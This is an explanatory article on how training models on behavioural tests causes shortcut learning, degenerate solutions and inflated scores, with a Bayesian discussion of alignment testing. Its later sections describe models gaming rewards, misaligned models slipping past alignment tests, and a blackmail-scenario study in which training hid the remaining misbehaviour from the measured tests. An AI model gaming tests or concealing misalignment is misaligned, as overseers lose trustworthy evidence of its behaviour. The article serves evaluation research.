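# Training on behavioural tests: how it causes overfitting and inflated scores, and how to detect it

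## What behavioural tests are and why developers train on them

A behavioural test gives a machine-learning model a chosen input and compares the model's output with the output a correct model should give. A behavioural test suite is a collection of these tests, sorted by the ability each one checks. Researchers and companies use these suites to find faults in systems that process language, and they often repair a fault by training the model on more examples of the kind it got wrong.

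A sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative, might label "The movie was not good" as positive. Suppose its developers write a few hundred sentences with the same pattern, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest, and the test score rises from near zero to near 100%. The classifier may now handle negation, or it may only have learned to label any sentence containing "not" as negative. That shortcut gives the right label for every test sentence but the wrong one for "The food is not poor". The score would be the same in either case, even though researchers began writing behavioural tests to detect shortcuts of this kind.

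### What held-out data can miss

Developers usually evaluate a model by collecting examples of the task and splitting them into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, choose between designs on the development set, and use the test set only at the end. The examples in all three usually come from one source, and statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". This procedure guards well against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training examples would fail on the test set.

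A test set drawn from the same data as the training set does not guard against a spurious correlation, which is a feature that goes with the right answer in that data but not in general. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives a medical example. Researchers record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, and a model meant to detect the illness from speech learns to recognise the room instead. The test recordings come from the same two rooms, so the model does well on them too, and the fault appears only when someone tests it on recordings made elsewhere. One check the paper describes is to train a predictor on only the silent parts of the audio. If it does better than chance, something other than the voice reveals who is ill.

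Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran essentially the same check on text. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For a large dataset called SNLI, paid crowd workers received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done properly without the premises, but the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

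The clues, which the researchers called annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, workers often added a negative word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention.

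To measure how much this had inflated the scores of models that received both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and examples that it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three strong models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The Hard score is still far above chance, so the model had learned a good deal about inference, but less than its overall score suggested. Cleaning the data is hard because removing one artefact can create another. If one deletes every contradiction containing "no", for example, the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral examples.

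Language models also leave artefacts in the text they write. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses in the human-written SNLI data scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on GPT-4's data, which suggests that GPT-4's text contains similar artefacts in a stronger form.

Annotation artefacts show that a shortcut is available. To find out whether models take one, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed at three shortcuts in advance and built a test set, HANS, in which each of them fails half the time:

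- Lexical overlap: treat any hypothesis made up of words from the premise as entailed. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: treat any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed. This fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: treat any complete grammatical unit of the premise as entailed. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

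The MultiNLI training set gave reason to expect that models would learn the lexical overlap rule, since 2,158 examples agree with the rule and 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could account for them by learning another shortcut about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set after training on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, when guessing would give 50%. The sentences are somewhat confusing, since crowd workers got only 76% of them right, against 97% for linguists. But the workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct (75% and 77%), while BERT's errors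 were almost all on pairs where the shortcut fails, so a shortcut explains them much better than difficulty does. McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to the training data, since BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require it to tell subject from object.

Researchers still use HANS as a diagnostic. In *UNMASK* (2026), a conventionally trained BERT scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the pairs that break each of the three rules, and 52.4% over the whole set (all averages over three training runs). A program that always answered "entailed" would score about the same over the whole set. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced a suite that adds negation, position and style to the three HANS shortcuts, and that year's large language models still showed shortcut behaviour on it.

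### From challenge sets to test suites

HANS tests three suspicions about one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general procedure, CheckList, based on software engineering, where testers routinely check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tester draws up a grid in which the rows are abilities the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation, fairness or resistance to typing errors, and the columns are three types of test. Templates then generate many test cases to fill the cells. For example, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences.

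The terms for the parts of a suite come mostly from HateCheck, a suite for hate speech detectors by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, and from Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. A **test case** is an input, or a small group of related inputs, together with the expected behaviour: "The movie was not good", expected output "negative". A **functionality** is the specific behaviour that a group of cases checks, here "a negated positive statement is negative". Related functionalities form a **functionality class**, here negation. The **pass rate** of a functionality $F$ is the share of its cases on which the model behaves as expected,

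$$s_F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} b_t ,$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the model passes case $t$ and 0 if it fails. Luz de Araujo and Roth score a whole suite by the plain average of these pass rates, so a functionality with thirty cases counts for as much as one with thousands.

The three types of test differ in what counts as a pass. A *minimum functionality test* pairs a simple input with its correct label. "The food is not poor" should be classified as positive or neutral, but on sentences like it Ribeiro and colleagues measured failure rates of 54.2% for Google's commercial sentiment model and 29.4% for Amazon's. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant and requires the prediction to stay the same. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment, yet Google's model failed 20.8% of such location swaps. In a *directional expectation test*, the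 change should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but Google's model failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases like this. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions with one another, so testers can often run them on unlabelled text.

CheckList's best evidence for behavioural testing is its results on BERT. After training on a standard set of film reviews, BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out review sentences that contained a negation. By the usual measure it could handle negation, but it failed 84.8% of the test cases that resemble "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The change from films to airlines cannot be the main reason, because BERT failed none of the plain airline sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary".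 RoBERTa, a closely related model, failed only 7.2% of the same negation cases, but it failed 30.2% of the cases in which neutral words separate the negation from the word it negates.

HateCheck applied the approach to a single task in more depth. It has 3,728 test cases for 29 functionalities in 11 classes, which Röttger and colleagues chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen functionalities cover kinds of hateful text, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as reclaimed slurs or posts that quote an insult to condemn it. One of the harmless kinds is negated hate, with the pattern "No [group] deserves to die". Two BERT detectors got 12.8% and 12.0% of the negated hate cases right, and Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, got 3.8%. A high pass rate on one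 functionality means little without the rate on its opposite, because a model can achieve it by giving nearly every case the same label. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, got 96.2% of the negated hate cases right, but it labelled nearly everything harmless and caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases.

This test design still exposes failures in models newer than those it was first used on. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3, a large language model from Meta, had an average error on HateCheck of 36.95% for negated hate and 93.75% for posts that quote hate to denounce it. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the method to Southeast Asian languages.

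### The dilemma

A behavioural test suite gives developers a list of failures, with examples, that they can try to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model that had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs, which it planned to fix in the next version. Röttger and colleagues suggest fixing such failures by collecting or writing training examples that resemble the failed tests. They expected this to help the models they had examined, but warned that the new data might introduce unforeseen biases. McCoy and colleagues had already tried something similar by adding 30,000 pairs with the same structure as HANS to BERT's training data. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% for all three rules, including the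 cases it had nearly always got wrong.

Röttger and colleagues caution that even when a model has had no contact with the tests, a pass shows only the absence of one particular weakness. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) call it "a risky affair" to use the same suite naively for both training and evaluation, because the model may learn spurious correlations from the cases. When they trained detectors on HateCheck, performance did not improve on every kind of test. Their 2023 paper describes a dilemma in which developers who ignore the feedback lose a chance to make the model more trustworthy, while those who train on it risk recreating the problem the tests were meant to expose, with a model that fits the covered cases and a score that overstates its performance on everything else.

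Holding out some test cases does not solve the problem, because the cases for one functionality often come from the same few templates, and a random split puts near-copies on both sides. Words that happen to correlate with a label in the training cases also correlate with it in the held-out cases. The result is another i.i.d. evaluation, on a much narrower body of text than SNLI. Behavioural tests also have limited coverage. The CheckList suite for sentiment tests whether the prediction stays the same when "Mary" is changed to "Maria", but it has no such test for the names of organisations, so a model could fail badly on those and still get a perfect score. Luz de Araujo and Roth wanted to measure what happens when people train on behavioural tests, and they say explicitly that their work does not recommend doing so.

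Developers of today's language models face the same choice with different tests. IFEval, a popular benchmark, uses just 25 constraint templates to check whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report that developers commonly generate training data for this skill, in at least one case from IFEval's own list of constraints. Leading models of that year scored below 50% on 58 new constraints. In alignment work, the tests are staged situations in which a model could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic trained models on close imitations of such scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that measured misbehaviour then fell on those scenarios but not on separate audits. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes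 the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

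## How tests become a training loss, and which shortcuts satisfy it

A model either passes or fails a behavioural test, and the usual way of training a classifier cannot use that result directly. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers a number called the loss. A small step almost never turns a fail into a pass, so the pass rate gives no direction to move in. To train on a test, developers have to replace it with a loss that varies smoothly with the model's predictions and is low when the model passes. Training may then lower the loss in ways that have little to do with the ability the testers meant to measure.

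In their 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote a loss for each of CheckList's three types of test and trained BERT models on three CheckList suites. The suites covered sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification (deciding whether two questions ask the same thing) and reading comprehension (picking out the words of a passage that answer a question). Each model first learned its task from ordinary data, which were film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), question pairs from the website Quora, or Wikipedia passages with questions (the SQuAD dataset). It then trained on cases from the suite. The worst failures came from the simplest version of this second stage, in which the model saw only suite cases.

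### A loss for each type of test

Minimum functionality tests have the same form as ordinary training examples, so they can use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ (with natural logarithms), which is 0.51 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Even here, a prediction can pass the test and still have a high loss. SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, but the sentiment suite also has cases marked "neutral" and "not negative". Luz de Araujo and Roth counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between 1/3 and 2/3. For "not negative" cases, they set the training target for that probability at 2/3. A model that gives such a case a 0.99 probability of being positive passes the test, but its loss is 1.54, compared with 0.64 for a model that gives 2/3, so training moves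 the model away from a prediction that passes.

An invariance test supplies no label to train towards. For each original input, the researchers picked one altered version at random at every training step and computed the cross-entropy between the model's two predictions:

$$\ell(\hat{y}_0, \hat{y}_i) = -\sum_{k} \hat{y}_0[k]\,\log \hat{y}_i[k]$$

Here $\hat{y}_0$ is the list of probabilities the model gives for the original, $\hat{y}_i$ is the list for the altered version, and $k$ runs over the labels. Suppose the model gives "positive" and "negative" the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for a tweet about a flight to Cuba, and (0.6, 0.4) once "Cuba" becomes "Canada". The loss is $-0.9\log 0.6 - 0.1\log 0.4$, or about 0.55. This would pass the test, since "positive" is the likelier label both times, but training can still reduce the loss.

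If the model had given (0.9, 0.1) both times, the loss would have been 0.33 rather than zero, because cross-entropy includes the model's uncertainty about the original as well as the disagreement between the two predictions. A model that answers (0.5, 0.5) to both versions is consistent but has a loss of 0.69, which is higher than the loss for the pair that disagreed. For any given original prediction, the loss is lowest when the second prediction matches it, but it reaches zero only when the model is also completely certain.

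The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model that outputs (1, 0) for every input has a loss of $-1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$ on every pair, the same as a model that classifies every sentence correctly with full confidence.

Reading comprehension needs a small adjustment because the model answers with a position in the text, giving each word one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. If "Chicago" becomes "Los Angeles" in "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York", every later word moves one place, and the old position of "New York" now holds "to New". Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore compared the two predictions only on the words that both versions share. A model that always gives the same answer, such as the first word of the passage, still gets a loss of zero.

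For a directional test, they first measured the size of the violation, $\epsilon$, and then used the loss

$$\ell = -\log(1 - \epsilon).$$

When the test adds "You are lame." to a tweet, $\epsilon$ is the rise in the probability of "positive", or zero if there is no rise. A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 gives a loss of 0.11, and one from 0.2 to 0.9 gives 1.20. The sentiment suite has four rules of this kind. Depending on the test, the change must not make the prediction more positive, more negative, more confident or less confident. A model whose prediction never changes satisfies all four, even if it is uncertain.

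### Passing by always giving the same answer

The invariance and directional tests of Ribeiro and colleagues compare a model's predictions only with one another. This works well in evaluation, because the model has already learned the task from other data and is unlikely to give the same answer to every input. But when the same tests supply the loss, any parameters that make the loss small will do, and giving the same answer to every input is much easier to learn than the task. Such a trivial policy is called a degenerate solution.

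To see whether this happens in practice, Luz de Araujo and Roth examined a sentiment model whose second training stage contained only invariance and directional tests. After that stage, the model predicted "negative" for 95.18% of ordinary film reviews, although only 47.25% were negative. Even if all its "positive" predictions were correct, its accuracy was at most about 52%, down from 91.74% after the first stage.

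On the labelled cases of the suite, which this model had not trained on, it had the opposite bias. It called only 0.29% of them negative, when the true share is 43.42%, so it must have misclassified more than 99 in 100 of the negative ones. The model had learned to distinguish film reviews from suite text and give them opposite answers. Because an original sentence and its altered version always come from the same kind of text, this policy satisfies the loss as well as a single constant answer would. The second stage contained no film reviews, so no term in the loss depended on how the model classified them.

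In the paraphrase task, by comparison, directional tests come with a known answer: if two questions mention the same place, changing the place in one means they are no longer duplicates. Luz de Araujo and Roth could therefore train on these tests as ordinary labelled cases. A paraphrase model trained only on invariance and directional tests called 58.70% of ordinary question pairs "not duplicate", close to the true share of 63.25%. A modest number of labels was apparently enough to keep the model from giving every pair the same answer.

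Training on labelled cases did not stop the reading-comprehension model from failing on ordinary passages. Its suite has about 10,000 labelled cases and 2,000 invariance cases, and the model trained on both. During this training, its share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD fell from 84.58% to 3.82%, while its average pass rate on the suite rose from about 56% to about 90%. These pass rates are estimates derived from a combined score that the paper reports. The researchers read the outputs and found that some of their models returned the first word of the passage, a full stop or an empty string, but only on invariance tests and ordinary SQuAD passages. The same models answered the labelled tests almost perfectly.

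The likely reason is again that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart. The labelled cases come from templates, such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." followed by the question "Who is not an intern?". The invariance cases are real Wikipedia passages from SQuAD with a small change, such as a typo in the question. Only the right answer lowers the loss on the templated cases, but any constant answer lowers it on the SQuAD cases. The model could therefore keep its reading ability on the templates and lose it on the passages that resembled its original task.

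Luz de Araujo and Roth ran the same second stage with seven other training methods. Four of those models also collapsed, to below 2% on SQuAD, while three stayed above 83%. It seems that the loss allows both a sensible solution and a degenerate one, and that which one a model reaches depends on details of the procedure or on luck. Adding ordinary SQuAD examples to the second stage also kept the plainly trained model above 83%.

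Much larger language models have reached degenerate solutions by the same route. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. At first this is a reasonable stand-in for correctness, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. With about 17,400 training problems, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems initially rose about as fast as if it had been trained with the correct answers.

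After roughly 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall, and it collapsed just as the reward suddenly jumped. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every prompt is an optimal policy under this reward, because it depends on agreement, not correctness. Anyone who watched only the training reward would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

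Two outputs in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggest that the underlying ability can survive this. A smaller model, trained on science problems with the same kind of majority-vote reward, was asked how much sucrose a solution needs and what the maximum speed of a wheel is. Its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but its final answer to both problems was 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

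Training for consistency can still be worthwhile. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do much more of it, because many faults of language models show up only when someone compares answers to related prompts. One such fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. But they add that developers should combine a consistency loss with an ordinary loss that depends on correct answers or external rewards, to prevent trivial solutions. Otherwise, a model might become so cautious that it avoids contradicting itself by never committing to an answer.

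Another safeguard is to fix the target before training starts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a prompt in the same way with and without irrelevant additions, such as a leading question or a jailbreak (text intended to get round the model's refusals). One of their two methods trains the model's written output, using the model's own responses as training data. Those responses differ from prompt to prompt, so a constant reply would not match them. The method reduced both sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. However, it can only make the model consistent with what it already does. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had set up to study the problem.

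### Templates with opposite labels

Labels that vary within the same kind of text rule out the constant answer, but they still allow subtler shortcuts. The paraphrase suite has a functionality for symmetric relations, where the order of the names doesn't matter, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates. Another covers asymmetric relations, where the order does matter, so "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not duplicates. The templates for the two functionalities are almost identical, and only the relation changes.

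Suppose we train a model on the dating questions and keep the lying questions for evaluation. Every training case is a pair of questions with the names swapped, labelled "duplicate". The rule "if the names are swapped, answer duplicate" passes all of these cases, as well as new dating cases with unseen names. The same rule gets every lying case wrong. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on one kind of case makes a model worse at another.

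Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models could do better on such tests when they had trained on neither functionality. A model that has never seen the name-swapping pattern cannot have learned the wrong rule about it, so it falls back on what it learned from ordinary question pairs. Training on closely related cases can therefore do harm, and a developer who fixes one reported failure with a batch of similar examples may create the opposite failure in related cases. HateCheck contains many closely related cases by design, since its harmless cases imitate its hateful ones.

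Training on both functionalities removes this shortcut, because the form of the questions no longer predicts the label. The model then has to use the relation, but it could do so by memorising which label goes with each relation word in the suite. That would be enough to pass every case in the suite, but it would not help with relations that the templates do not contain.

Errors in the suite also become more serious when a model trains on it. In the released CheckList suite, the asymmetric cases had the label "duplicate", apparently by mistake, and Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected it before training. With the original labels, the name-swapping rule would have passed both functionalities. A model trained on them would have learned that "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" means the same as "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?", and scored full marks for it. People who use a suite only for evaluation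 can find such a mistake by investigating why a good model fails the mislabelled cases. They lose that clue if the model has trained on the mistake, because it then passes those cases.

### Directional tests that a confident model cannot fail

Some of the directional tests for sentiment had a different defect. Many models would pass them whatever they had learned. One functionality puts "I used to think" in front of a statement, as in "I used to think this is an incredible food". The model passes if its confidence in its original prediction does not rise. But the BERT model trained only on film reviews already had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite. If a model is certain of its original prediction, its confidence cannot rise, so it passes even if that prediction is wrong.

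These cases contribute little to training for the same reason. If confidence starts at 0.97, the largest possible violation is 0.03 and the largest possible loss is about 0.03, less than a tenth of the loss in the Cuba example. Luz de Araujo and Roth report that the loss on the directional tests was close to zero from the start. The cases still count towards the pass rate, and a reader of the score cannot tell how many passes were guaranteed.

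The researchers also doubt that these tests measure what they are supposed to. Several tests use a model's confidence as a measure of how strong the sentiment is. Adding "very" to a statement should make it stronger, so the test requires that confidence does not drop. But a classifier can be unsure because a sentence is ambiguous or difficult, not because its sentiment is mild. The researchers suggest using intensity tests only for tasks whose labels come in degrees, where the model's output can express how strong a sentiment is.

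### Why a random split does not reveal the shortcut

Holding out cases at random would not have exposed the name-swapping rule. If the template behind the dating questions produces a thousand pairs and the developers train on five hundred, the other five hundred have different names but the same wording and label. A model using the rule would pass them all, so it would appear to have learned something general when it had learned only one fact about one template.

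*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) measures how far this can inflate a score on datasets that pair English questions with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The researchers built a deliberately limited system that picks a query template from its training data and fills the gaps with words from the question, so it cannot produce a kind of query it has not seen. With the usual random split of questions, the system scored 80% on a dataset of students' questions about university courses and 95% on one about restaurants.

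Those scores were possible because the course dataset has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, ignoring names and numbers. Most test questions were new phrasings of a query from the training set. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept all phrasings of a query on the same side of the split, the template system scored 0% on every dataset because it cannot compose new queries. Neural models that could in principle compose them also scored lower. One fell from 70% to 0% on the course questions, though only from 51% to 32% on a set of flight bookings. On three smaller datasets with little repetition, the template system scored 0% or 1% even with the random split. The inflation comes from the repetition, and a behavioural test suite generated from templates is repetitive by construction.

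How much of a good score reflects learning that carries over to new kinds of questions varies from case to case. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) uses almost 900,000 questions generated from templates, each paired with a formal query. It compares a model's output with the correct query using BLEU, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. One model scored 85.08 on a random split, where the test questions were new but came from templates it had trained on, and 54.39 on questions from unfamiliar templates. The two models that improved most with additional training data also improved on the unfamiliar templates, so they had learned something that carried over, but the random split greatly exaggerated how much.

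Keeping templates apart is not always enough, because a program that generates problems can leave other traces in them. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic puzzles that list some facts and rules and ask whether a given statement follows. They wrote two programs to generate the puzzles. One chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true, while the other decided which statements were true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both programs could produce every possible puzzle, and the correct way to solve the puzzles was the same for both.

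A model trained on puzzles from the facts-first program scored between 95.5% and 99.9% on new puzzles from that program, depending on how many steps of reasoning they required. On six-step puzzles from the other program it scored 57.3%, not far above guessing. BERT has enough capacity to solve every puzzle in the space, as Zhang and colleagues showed by constructing a set of parameters by hand that does so. But the trained model had learned statistical clues instead. One of the simplest is the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to follow when there are more of them. Training on both programs together gave near-perfect scores on new puzzles from both, but when the researchers slightly modified one of the programs, accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2%.

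Developers who do split by template get a test set with narrower coverage. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the structure of forms and tables, assigns whole templates to either training or testing. Its 1,100 test documents come from just 11 templates. Government and immigration forms make up more than a quarter of the training templates but none of the test templates. The test documents each have four to six regions, while the training documents have one to eight, so the score doesn't measure performance on the simplest and most complex layouts. Coverage is even narrower in a behavioural suite with only two or three templates for a functionality, where holding one out may mean testing on a single sentence pattern.

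## Why passing a test means less once the model was trained on it

A test result is evidence about a model only if good models are more likely to pass than bad ones. Training on the test makes both more likely to pass, but it can raise the bad models' pass rate more because that rate starts lower. In 2025, alignment researchers used a simple thought experiment to debate how much evidence a pass still provides, after such training, that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend even when nobody is checking.

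### Keeping the test until the end

Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. They pick an idea at random, train a model and run the test only after training. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea.

Of every 100 models trained this way, about 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same result, with $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test":

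$$P(A\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)+P(T\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=0.5$$

The test has raised the chance from 10% to 50%. Only 18 in 100 models pass, so the developers will need five or six training runs on average to get one that passes, and they will discard the others.

Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. The thought experiment assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, in that a tiny change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change, since it lowers the loss without the model having to improve in any other way. If this happens for every model that failed, all 100 models pass, but still only 10 are aligned. In the formula, $P(T\mid A)$ and $P(T\mid \neg A)$ both become 1, so the probability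 that a passing model is aligned is 10%, the same as before the test.

In an analogy from the same debate, someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If they stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first person to succeed probably speaks French. But if they first put up a poster showing the sentence and the prize, the first person to succeed may have looked up the translation.

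The 10% result is less certain than the 50% result, which follows from the stated numbers. The 10% is a prediction about what training would do, and it will be wrong if becoming aligned is an easier way for the model to pass than circumventing the test. The name-swapping rule in the paraphrase suite shows that a test can have an easy workaround, but not that every test does.

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that alignment is either easy, so that every idea works, or hard, so that none does, and that the chance of the easy case is 10%. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence for the hard case. Developers who keep trying until something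 passes will eventually get a passing model in either case, so their overall chance of getting an aligned one is 10%, the same as without a test. Real training ideas probably fall between full independence and this all-or-nothing case, since they tend to come from the same people and share the same blind spots.

The example also assumes a generous base rate (the share of models that are aligned before any testing) and a good test. Its proponent concedes that if only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes a test kept until the end has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five such tests would raise that to about 24% if their errors were independent, which is unlikely when one team wrote them all with the same kinds of misbehaviour in mind.

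### Which tests to train on

A reply to this argument points out that the training loss already contains many rough measures of good behaviour. Training signals and tests are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what developers want, and keeping every good proxy out of training would make aligned models rarer. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows what is at stake:

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

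The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. The second is the base rate as odds. In the original example, the two factors are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds.

Training on a proxy can change both the share of aligned models and the test's likelihood ratio. If it made the test useless, with a likelihood ratio of 1, but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would have a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%. The reply suggests that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is not yet capable enough to fake good behaviour, provided that the values it picks up then persist. Training on the proxy also makes more sense for developers who can afford only one or two runs and so cannot discard four models out of five.

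A badly chosen proxy can favour worse models. If training penalises a model for admitting mistakes, a mostly honest model with small faults may score lower than one that conceals everything. The likelihood ratio could then fall below 1, and discarding the models that fail would remove the better ones.

No general rule favours keeping a test out of training, as the reply says. But developers who have trained on a test can no longer use it to find out whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, because every model passes either way. They need another test that training has not affected, so they must decide which proxies to use for training and which to reserve for measurement. The separate audits in Anthropic's blackmail experiments served as reserved tests. Reserved tests are useful only if they catch different failures from the training tests, because if the same shortcut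 passes both, training has spoiled both.

Pass rates on a behavioural test suite lose their meaning in a similar way, and the size of the error depends on coverage. Take some purely illustrative numbers. A suite covers 30% of the behaviours that matter, and after training on it a model passes 95% of tests on those behaviours. It would pass 60% of tests on the other 70%, but nobody has written them. The developers report 95%, while the true average is

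$$0.3\times 95\% + 0.7\times 60\% = 70.5\%.$$

If the model had a 60% pass rate on all behaviours before training, then training raised its true average by 10.5 points, not the 35 that the suite shows. If training had also lowered the pass rate on the uncovered behaviours from 60% to 45%, through the kind of negative transfer described earlier, the true average would still be 60%. There would be no overall gain, although the reported score would be 95% in both cases.

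### Goodhart's law

The general principle is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in machine learning, the law predicts that optimising a proxy should at first improve performance on the true objective, then reduce it once the correlation between the two breaks down.

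Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the answers with both reward models. The large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

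They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-$n$ sampling stayed much closer to the original model than reinforcement learning did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-$n$, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Under reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

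However, when Gao and colleagues compared selection and reinforcement learning at the same small-model score, the true scores were fairly similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This suggests that selection is safer largely because it raises the score slowly, and that selecting hard enough would cause much the same trouble.

Part of the trouble is plain noise. If a score is the sum of true quality $X$ and independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, then only a fraction

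$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of any lead in the score is real on average. With a quarter as much variance in the noise as in the quality, that is 80%. Noise of this kind makes a high score exaggerated but never makes a higher score a bad sign. The eventual fall in the true score must have another cause, such as answers that exploit faults in the small reward model.

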